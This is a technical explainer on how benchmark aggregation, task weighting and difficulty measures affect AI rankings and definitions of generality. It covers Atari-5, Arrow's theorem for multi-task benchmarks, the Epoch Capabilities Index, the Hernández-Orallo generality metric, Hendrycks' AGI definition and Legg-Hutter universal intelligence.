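- **RL Unplugged** tests agents that learn from recorded play. Across 46 Atari games and seven learning methods, the average correlation between the ranking on one game and the ranking by median score was about 0.49, which means they disagreed on about one pair in four.
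- **Long Range Arena** tests models on long inputs. The overall winner didn't come first on any of the five individual tasks for which Dehghani and colleagues list the leaders. In their four examples of leaving one task out, the winner changed twice.

VTAB also accidentally gives one kind of computer-generated image double weight in its mean, because two of its tasks use the same images, one for counting objects and one for judging distance.

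A ranking can change this much even when everyone uses the same suite. Dehghani and colleagues warn that when a field has no standard suite, researchers can end up choosing tests that favor their own method.

Tests of agents built from language models show similar instability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looks for small subsets of tasks that preserve the ranking from the full test. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. Random subsets did well on average, but the correlation fell as low as −0.19 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The ranking from that subset had almost no relation to the full ranking. For subsets of tasks of intermediate difficulty, the correlation never fell below 0.56. That low also occurred on SciCode, which has few such tasks.

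Tasks of intermediate difficulty work well because a task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, can't separate the agents. But a subset chosen this way suits the agents available at the time, and it leaves out the hardest tasks, where a much better agent would stand out. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) raises the related problem that curated suites usually stay fixed when the available models or the purpose of the test changes.

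### Replacing 57 Atari games with five

Testing on fewer tasks saves a lot of money. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimates that running Agent57 once on all 57 Atari games would cost about $31,000 to $110,000 in rented computing. Researchers had long used smaller sets, but they chose the games ad hoc, and the sets differed from paper to paper. Aitchison and colleagues instead searched for the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score on all 57.

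They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each with scores on at least 40 games. They then converted every human-normalised percentage x to log₁₀(1 + x), counting negative scores as 0, so that a few enormous scores wouldn't dominate. For each set of five games, they fitted a formula of this form:

log₁₀(1 + predicted median) = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₃s₃ + c₄s₄ + c₅s₅

Here s₁ to s₅ are an algorithm's converted scores on the five games, and the fit determines the weights c₁ to c₅. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts a median of 0 for a random player. The 56 eligible games give about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Aitchison and colleagues kept the set whose formula made the smallest errors on algorithms left out of the fitting.

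The winning games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the converted medians that the formula accounts for.

| Games used | R² | Approximate error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| The seven games of an early DQN paper | 0.756 | 39% |
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10% |
| Atari-10, which adds five more games | 0.992 | 7% |

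One well-chosen game predicts the median better than the seven games from the DQN paper. Pong, one of those seven, has almost no predictive value because most algorithms reach its maximum score.

A small subset is enough because many of the 57 games measure nearly the same thing. The most closely correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with very similar rules. Atari-5 accounts for 71.5 per cent of the variation in converted scores over the whole suite. It predicts scores poorly for games where rewards are rare and hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about those games to test on them separately.

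"Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games" also tests Atari-5 on a paper that wasn't used in the fitting. The medians of that paper's four algorithms differed from the predictions by an average of 18.9 per cent, and two of the algorithms swapped ranks. IQN had a median of 129 and C51 a median of 109, but Atari-5 predicted 95 and 96. The tested paper's main conclusion would have been the same, since its own algorithm still ranked above both and below Rainbow.

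No choice of subset can eliminate this kind of error. If two algorithms differ only on a game that the subset leaves out, the subset gives them the same score even though one is better on the full set. Aitchison and colleagues prove that a weighted sum with no negative weights can hide such an improvement but can't turn it into a decline.

Atari-5 also has the same weaknesses as the median. It ranks MuZero (2,091) above Agent57 (1,817), as the median does, even though only Agent57 beats the human reference on every game. A subset fitted to the capped mean or the 5th percentile might contain quite different games.

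### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

A suite of near-identical games gives stable rankings but tests few abilities. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) ask whether a suite of diverse tasks can still produce a ranking that irrelevant changes don't affect.

They start from a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, again with tasks as the voters. It concerns benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. Arrow's theorem, in this setting, states that no such benchmark can meet all four of these conditions:

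- No single task dictates the final order.
- If one model ranks above another on every task, it ranks above it in the final order.
- The final order of two models depends only on how those two rank against each other on each task, so other models are irrelevant to it.
- The benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and it gives a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

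Popular benchmarks break the third condition. HELM, a large suite for language models, ranks each model by how often it beats another model on a task. Among the four invented agents, this rule puts C just ahead of B, as Elo did. Without D, B comes first with 10 wins, ahead of C with 8 and A with 6, so the winner depends on whether D is included. Zhang and Hardt saw similar changes in HELM's accuracy results when they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added the rest.

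A mean of scores avoids this problem if the normaliser is fixed, because B's mean doesn't depend on D. But it is sensitive to the scale of each task. If a tester halves every agent's capped score on tasks 7 and 8, the agents keep their order on both tasks, but B's capped mean drops to 0.5 and C's to 0.525, so C takes the lead. Errors in a task's answer key can have a similar effect, because if some of its answers are random, they shrink the gaps between models on that task without favouring any model.

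To measure the trade-off, Zhang and Hardt define a suite's diversity as

1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

for n tasks and m models. To find S, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, subtract the average of these totals from each one, and sum the squares of the differences. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the running example, the rank totals are 23, 17, 16 and 24, so S is 50 and the diversity is 0.84.

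Zhang and Hardt measure sensitivity as the largest change in the final ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, an irrelevant change is one that alters a task but keeps the models in the same order on that task. For benchmarks that combine rankings, it is adding other models. Zhang and Hardt approximate the largest change because finding it exactly would take too much computing.

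"Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks" measured seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. In both groups, suites with more diverse tasks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. One extreme is a single task copied many times, which has no diversity and perfect stability, and the other is a suite of random rankings. No existing suite achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between these extremes.

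This pattern was observed in 18 suites, and Arrow's theorem doesn't imply it. The theorem doesn't measure how unstable a ranking will be, and it doesn't apply to averages of scores. The sensitivity measure is also based on the most damaging changes, so it doesn't show how often ordinary revisions to a suite would reorder the models. But the result does count against treating a stable ranking as proof of a good suite, because a designer can always make the ranking more stable by adding tasks similar to those already there.

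### Estimating difficulty and ability together

An average is also hard to interpret when agents have taken different tests. A model that took only easy tests may have a higher average than a better model that took only hard ones. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for students who sit different exams, deals with this by estimating the tests' difficulty and the test-takers' ability at the same time.

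Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar method to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with ability. If the slope is steep, scores go from near zero to near 100 per cent over a narrow range of ability.

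Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 1 and 3. A model with an ability of 2 should score 73 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. If one model took only the easier benchmark and scored 73 per cent, and another took only the harder one and scored 27 per cent, the formula would give both an ability of 2, while a plain average would put them 46 points apart.

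The difficulties aren't known in advance, so the method has to estimate them from models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. To fix the zero point and unit of the scale, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

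On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65, the highest at the time. The abilities also predict a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One index value corresponds to very different scores on different tests. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an index of 142 and scores 78 per cent on a mock version of a school mathematics competition, but 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

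Item response models still depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two parts of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the fit. Fitting the model to individual questions would help, but many benchmarks publish only overall scores.

The curves also add weights, because a benchmark is most informative about a model whose ability lies on the steep part of the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, shows this with a toy version of the index. One hypothetical score on a benchmark gives an ability of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95 per cent on the same benchmark gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The curve is nearly flat at 95 per cent, so a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability. The size of a gap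 in the index also depends on the shape of the curve. *General capability*, another forum post, compares the index to IQ, where equal gaps in the number needn't be equal gaps in ability.

A single ability number also doesn't show which tasks an agent does well on. If all the slopes are positive, the agent with the higher ability has the higher predicted score on every task. But A wins on tasks 1 to 3 and B wins on tasks 4 to 8, so no choice of abilities can reproduce their results, and the fit has to treat part of each agent's record as error.

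Ho and colleagues find such errors in real results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, which found that a second dimension explains much of what the first does not. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

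The single number nevertheless predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² was 0.81. This suggests that current models that do well on one benchmark in the collection tend to do well on the others, but it isn't evidence that they would do equally well on kinds of work the collection leaves out. Epoch AI adds that developers can train models to score highly on particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models.

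### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

Since weights can reverse rankings, it is natural to ask whether "general" means anything until someone specifies the weights. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it doesn't. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Majumdar defines it relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over them, a performance measure from 0 to 1, and a budget of resources such as computing and time. An agent has to satisfy nine conditions, including adapting to new tasks, transferring skills and staying within constraints. The most relevant one here is breadth:

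the probability, under μ, that the agent scores at least θ is at least 1 − δ

The threshold θ is the lowest score that counts as competent, and δ is the largest share of the total task weight on which the agent may score below θ. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the agent must score at least 0.5 on tasks that carry at least 90 per cent of the weight.

According to Majumdar's first theorem, an agent can count as AGI under one task distribution but not under another. In the proof, an agent scores higher on task A than on task B. One distribution puts all its weight on A and the other puts all its weight on B. The thresholds are set between the two scores, so the agent counts as AGI only under the first distribution. The theorem assumes only that the agent's performance varies between tasks and that any distribution is allowed.

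This shows that the definition depends on μ, but the example is extreme. A distribution with a single task is the opposite of what people mean by breadth, and the proof also relies on choosing the thresholds to fit. An agent's status need not change with the distribution. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, C passes the breadth condition under every weighting of the eight tasks, because it scores 0.6 on all of them.

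Majumdar also proves that if an agent fails on at least one task in the family, an evaluator can move enough weight onto that task to make the agent fail the breadth condition. Majumdar describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small, but the proof covers only changes larger than δ. For example, if the definition tolerates failures on 10 per cent of the weight and the agent fails on 4 per cent, the evaluator has to move more than 6 percentage points. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for an agent whose failures already reach the tolerated limit.

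Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score over all distributions on a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task. He concludes that no threshold on average performance can define AGI for every distribution at once. But the theorem implies that requiring a minimum score on every task would give such a definition. This standard is very strict and still depends on which tasks are in the family, but not on their weights. C meets it if the required score is 0.6.

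Testers can still make useful comparisons despite these results. C beats D on every task, so its average is higher under any distribution. When neither agent dominates, a tester can report the weights at which the order changes. On the capped mean, B is ahead of C only if tasks 4 to 8 carry more than 60 per cent of the weight. A company that knows its own mix of work can check whether those tasks exceed that share, even if nobody can say which agent is more general in the abstract.

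A tester can also defend one distribution over others. *AI GameStore* weights games by how likely people are to create and spread them, and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives more weight to environments that are simpler to describe. Majumdar allows this through claims about a restricted class of distributions. For example, a developer could claim that its agent passes the breadth condition whenever no single domain carries more than a fifth of the weight, and other people could try to disprove it.

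## Measuring generality separately from ability

An agent can raise its average score by solving harder tasks or by failing fewer easy ones, and the average doesn't show which it did. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose measuring ability and generality separately. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. A simple assistant could therefore be much more general than a highly able specialist.

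### Success plotted against difficulty

The method needs a difficulty h for every task and scores between 0 and 1. The agent's average score on tasks of difficulty h is ψ(h), and a plot of ψ against h is called the agent characteristic curve. Ability, which the paper calls capability, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that scores 1 on everything up to difficulty 3 and 0 on everything harder has an ability of 3.

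The next quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

For a given ability, M is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks, in which case M = Ψ²/2. The spread S measures how far the agent is from that pattern, and generality Γ is the reciprocal of the spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

An agent with a clean cut-off has a spread of 0 and infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't use the slope of the curve because real curves are often too jagged for their slope to be meaningful.

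Suppose two agents, E and F, face five levels of difficulty, each one unit wide.

| Agent | Scores, easiest to hardest | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| F | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Both agents average 0.5 and have the same ability, but E's generality is five times F's. The metric treats E's failures on hard tasks as the limit of its ability and F's failures on easy tasks as gaps. E is also more predictable, because anyone who knows a task's difficulty can say how E will do on four of the five levels.

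F may still earn reward on more kinds of task. If it earns half the available reward on every task, its participation is 100 per cent, while E earns nothing on the two hardest levels. Someone who needs at least partial results on every task would prefer F.

F's scores could also mean that it solves half the tasks at each level and fails the rest, perhaps because it can't handle a whole domain. The curve is the same in both cases. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the second case with two agents that each average 0.625 on six tasks. One scores above zero on every task and looks broader, but it gets every problem from one domain wrong. The other fails two tasks completely but does well on the easy problems, so their metric rates it as more general.

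The size of S depends on the difficulty scale, so they also define a normalised generality γ, which runs from −1 to 1. If the difficulties run from 0 to q, the calculation is

x = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

and γ is the square root of the size of x, with the sign of x. (The published formula omits the sign, which would require the square root of a negative number for any agent that does better on easy tasks.) A clean cut-off gives 1, equal scores at every difficulty give 0, and success on only the hardest tasks gives −1. E's γ is 0.98 and F's is 0.

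An agent that solves only trivial tasks can also have a γ of 1. This is intentional, but it means a generality score can make a weak agent look better than it is unless the tester reports its ability as well.

### The argument for testing generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use this metric to argue that researchers should stop testing language models for intelligence. They find three assumptions behind such tests:

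- **Generality:** a good system should do many different tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent what a system is able to do.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains a system's performance.

They keep the first and reject the other two.

Dhar and colleagues' first premise is that intelligence is a poor target. Researchers don't agree on a definition, and the models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. But test results are more closely related than this comparison suggests. In a study by Ho and colleagues, a single ability number predicted most benchmark scores fairly well. Dhar and colleagues respond to the general point about correlations by arguing that tasks with overlapping demands can produce correlated scores without any common capacity.

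The second premise is that a tester can accept generality without accepting stability or realism. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three games. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence", which can't meet the games' conflicting demands. Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, and conflicting demands would be a problem for the first engineer too. But the premise requires only the weaker and plausible claim that people can measure performance across many tasks without believing in a common cause.

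The third premise is that a mean isn't enough. Two systems can have the same mean even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest, as E and F show. Dhar and colleagues conclude that an evaluation must measure how success varies with difficulty. Yet they also define generality as expected performance over the task distribution, which is a mean.

Their formula for spread differs from the 2021 one as well. It measures how widely successes are scattered around their average difficulty:

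S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ = M/Ψ

It still ranks E above F, but an agent that solves only the two easiest of the five levels gets the same spread as one that solves only the two hardest. The original metric gives the first agent a γ of 1 and the second a γ of −1.

Dhar and colleagues argue that stability and realism add nothing. They say that fixing a set of tasks removes the difficulty structure, but a fixed set can include tasks of many difficulties. They also claim that their measure is stable when the task distribution shifts, but if the shift changes which tasks appear at each difficulty level, an agent that fails in one domain will score lower when that domain becomes more common.

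Finally, they offer a theorem that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm) when testing on n tasks with m examples of each. Their derivation includes a separate error of about 1/√n from the choice of tasks, but they leave it out of the final formula. A tester with a million examples from each of four tasks would still not know whether those four were representative.

The argument supports reporting both mean success and how success changes with difficulty. This requires no theory of intelligence, but it does require a measure of difficulty for every task. Dhar and colleagues define a task's difficulty by the resources needed to solve it.

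### Can testers fix difficulty without looking at the agents?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish intrinsic difficulty, which comes from the task, from extrinsic difficulty, which comes from other agents' results. For example, the number of smells a rat must remember measures intrinsic difficulty, while the share of agents that fail a task measures extrinsic difficulty.

Extrinsic difficulty depends on which agents take the test. In the running example, with scores capped at 1, the four agents' average is 0.4125 on every task, so all eight tasks look equally hard. Adding a copy of A would make tasks 1 to 3 the easiest, while adding a copy of B instead would make tasks 4 to 8 the easiest. The table places the tasks one unit apart in each order.

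| Agent | Ability | Spread with tasks 1 to 3 easiest | Spread with tasks 4 to 8 easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 5.48 |
| B | 5 | 5.48 | 0 |
| C | 4.8 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

Adding a copy of A makes A perfectly general and B as specialised as possible, with a γ of −1. Adding a copy of B reverses this. C and D have a γ of 0 in either order because their scores never change. Although C beats D on every task, D is more than twice as general on the unnormalised measure, because an agent that scores almost nothing has little success to spread.

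Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that copies of a specialised agent can distort population-based measures in this way, and they recommend using intrinsic difficulty where possible. The tester still has to decide which property of a task makes it hard, and that choice can change the results, as they show with 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. One difficulty measure counts how many of the ten flowers most similar to a given flower belong to another species. With that measure, the most general program combines a decision tree with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. The other measure counts the steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Under it, a support vector machine is the most general program, and the program with the most ability changes from a neural network to a linear discriminant.

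Difficulty can therefore be independent of the agents being tested, but this doesn't make any single measure of it correct. Even the resources a task needs depend on the solver, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person minutes and a calculator a fraction of a second.

A low generality score may mean either that the agent has odd gaps in its abilities or that the difficulty measure does not reflect what makes the tasks hard for it.

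### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their metric to new and existing data. These are some of their results.

| Test | Who took it | Difficulty based on | Mean γ | Correlation of γ with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
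| Smell memory | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers | 419 programs | Similar flowers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 programs | Decision-tree steps | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari | 23 AI systems, human reference | Share of agents below the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |

In the letter-series test, the task is to predict or fill in letters. Two programs that look for arithmetic patterns had high ability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with arithmetic patterns but failed simple series of other kinds, which is the kind of narrowness the metric is meant to detect.

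The object-recognition data have a similar weakness. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on the least distorted images, but none of the six types of neural network did. People had the highest generality and the highest ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues caution that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced much of the correlation between generality and ability.

In an earlier benchmark, simple reinforcement-learning programs had similar ability to people but were more general. In the mazes, 13 per cent of people had a negative γ, meaning they tended to fail easier mazes and solve harder ones. Each person attempted only 23 mazes, so a few careless mistakes could have contributed.

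The rats' low mean is harder to interpret. Researchers had used the test on the assumption that a rat remembers smells perfectly up to some limit and then fails. The curves showed no such limit, which is as much evidence against that assumption as of gaps in the rats' memory.

The high figure for Atari results partly from how the method labels difficulty. It labels a game hard if few agents beat the human on it, so the agents as a group must do worse on games labelled hard.

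The study also tested an old idea from psychology, that general intelligence matters less among people of high ability. In terms of the new measures, this would mean that agents with more ability are less general. Most of the correlations between ability and generality were close to zero or positive, which didn't support the idea. The clearest exception was the iris data, which showed a negative correlation, but this disappeared when the researchers used the other difficulty measure.

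### Levels and profiles of breadth

Other researchers define generality by the range of human abilities a system covers, so they don't have to order tasks by difficulty. Morris and colleagues (2023) rate the performance of narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their upper thresholds: an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo count as virtuoso narrow AI.

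A system with uneven abilities can thus earn a very high rating, but only as a "narrow" AI. The scheme has no category between narrow and general for a system that excels at half of all mental tasks and fails the rest. The upper general levels are hard to reach because the scheme compares systems with skilled adults. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of the scheme recognised only "emerging" general AI, which is below the "competent" level at the 50th percentile.

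*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates generality separately from autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Its five levels of generality depend on how many domains an agent has mastered, so AlphaGo can't reach a higher level by playing better Go. As with macro-averaging, though, the result depends on how the tester divides tasks into domains. B has mastered a single family of related tasks if tasks 4 to 8 are one game, but it could be rated much more general if they are five domains.

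*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological classification based on correlations between people's test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

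| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

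The cap on each domain limits how much a specialist can gain, so superhuman mathematics still earns only 10 points. But full marks in nine domains give a system 90 points even if it can't store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing each domain's score with the total. They also warn that developers can hide a missing ability, for example by giving a model a very long text to consult when it can't permanently learn the contents.

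Averages hide gaps within the domains too. GPT-5 earned its 6 points for auditory processing by recognising speech and producing a voice, and scored nothing for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm or judging music.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates the total with averages that penalise weak domains more heavily. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

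AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. Fourati's final score averages these results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, the latter based on a slightly different GPT-5 total of 58.

A system with perfect scores in nine domains and no memory would get about 38 instead of 90. The size of the penalty depends on how the formula handles a zero. Fourati replaces it with a millionth of a full domain score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using a thousandth would raise that to about 31, and leaving the zero in place would make it 0.

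Fourati supports the new score by noting that it is close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning tests. This is weak evidence, because those tests don't measure all ten domains. A better reason to penalise gaps is that the domains depend on one another. For example, an agent that forgets what it has learned will struggle with any project that takes weeks.

Using human tests is also a problem because people who do well in one of these domains tend to do well in the others, so an average hides less about a person than about GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that validating the tests on people can't establish that the tests measure the same abilities in machines.

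Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are also a matter of choice. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure cognitive rather than physical ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. With those weights, a system with full marks in every cognitive domain and none for sensing or movement would score 50 per cent.

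## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In tests based on human psychology, the designers choose the domains and the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove both choices. They score an agent on every environment a computer could simulate, and each environment's weight depends only on the length of its shortest description. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, animals and machines, and started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

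### Building the formula

At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's policy π can depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, which can also depend on this history. The environment's rewards define the agent's goal, so each environment is a complete task.

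Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice from the results and change its guess.

The next step is to add up the rewards. A discount factor would limit how far ahead an agent needs to plan. With γ = 0.95, the limit is about 20 steps, and some tasks need more. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

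V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The coin game meets this condition if the prize starts at 1/2 and halves each round. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head then has an expected total reward of 0.5.

The measure covers every computable environment, meaning one where a program can calculate the probabilities of observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter defend this limit by noting that no known law of physics is uncomputable. There are still infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight.

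The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen reference machine, which must be a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always needs a program about as long as itself. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

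Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves the weight. The reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of another program, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. An agent's universal intelligence is its weighted total over the set E of all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), for all μ in E

### Why simple environments count most

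Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, a person may have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem, since many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that prefer simple hypotheses will do better on average.

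A simple environment can be hard for an agent, because a short program can define a very hard problem, such as factoring a large number. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a world with complicated scenery that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The simplicity by which their measure weights tasks is therefore a different property from the difficulty that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use in their generality metric.

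Legg and Hutter argue that their measure ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess program Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has little weight and the program can't do anything else. A basic learner would score higher if it recorded the average reward that followed each action after each observation, usually took the action with the highest average and sometimes tried a random one. Learners that remember more of the past or plan further ahead would score higher still. Legg and Hutter base these rankings on general reasoning, since nobody can calculate the infinite sum.

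AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It initially gives each environment a probability based on the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these probabilities after every observation and reward, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected total reward when the environment is unknown and has these same initial probabilities. AIXI maximises this quantity by definition, so its top score is not evidence that the measure is good.

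No computer can run AIXI, but the theory still serves as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place "Universal AI" at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence that starts below human level.

### The same agents on two machines

The four invented agents can be scored this way if task 1 has a complexity of 1 bit, task 2 has 2 bits, and so on up to 8. Their scores must be capped at 1 because no environment may give a total reward above 1. A different reference machine might reverse the complexities, so that task 1 has 8 bits and task 8 has 1.

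| Agent | Task 1 simplest | Task 8 simplest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.121 | 0.969 |
| C | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.050 |

On the first machine, A scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875 and ranks first although it fails five of the eight tasks. An agent that performed only task 1 perfectly would score 0.5, more than the 0.496 for an agent that performed only the other seven perfectly. A narrow agent can therefore score very well if its few skills match the simplest environments. Deep Blue scores badly because its one skill is in a complex environment.

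On the second machine, A drops to last place and B rises to first. C and D score the same on both machines because each is equally good at every task.

A well-known theorem, stated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), says that for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that the complexities they give to any string differ by at most c bits. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), this constant can be as large as an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but a difference of c bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2^c. In the running example, changing the tasks' complexities by at most 7 bits each, less than one 8-bit character, moves A from first to last.

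### What Leike and Hutter proved

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how extreme the dependence on the machine can be. They discount future rewards and use a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 definition. The following results hold for any margin ε greater than 0, however small:

- For any reference machine used for scoring, there is a version of AIXI, built on another universal machine, that scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
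- For any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent, including one that never does anything, there is a reference machine on which it scores within ε of the best possible score.

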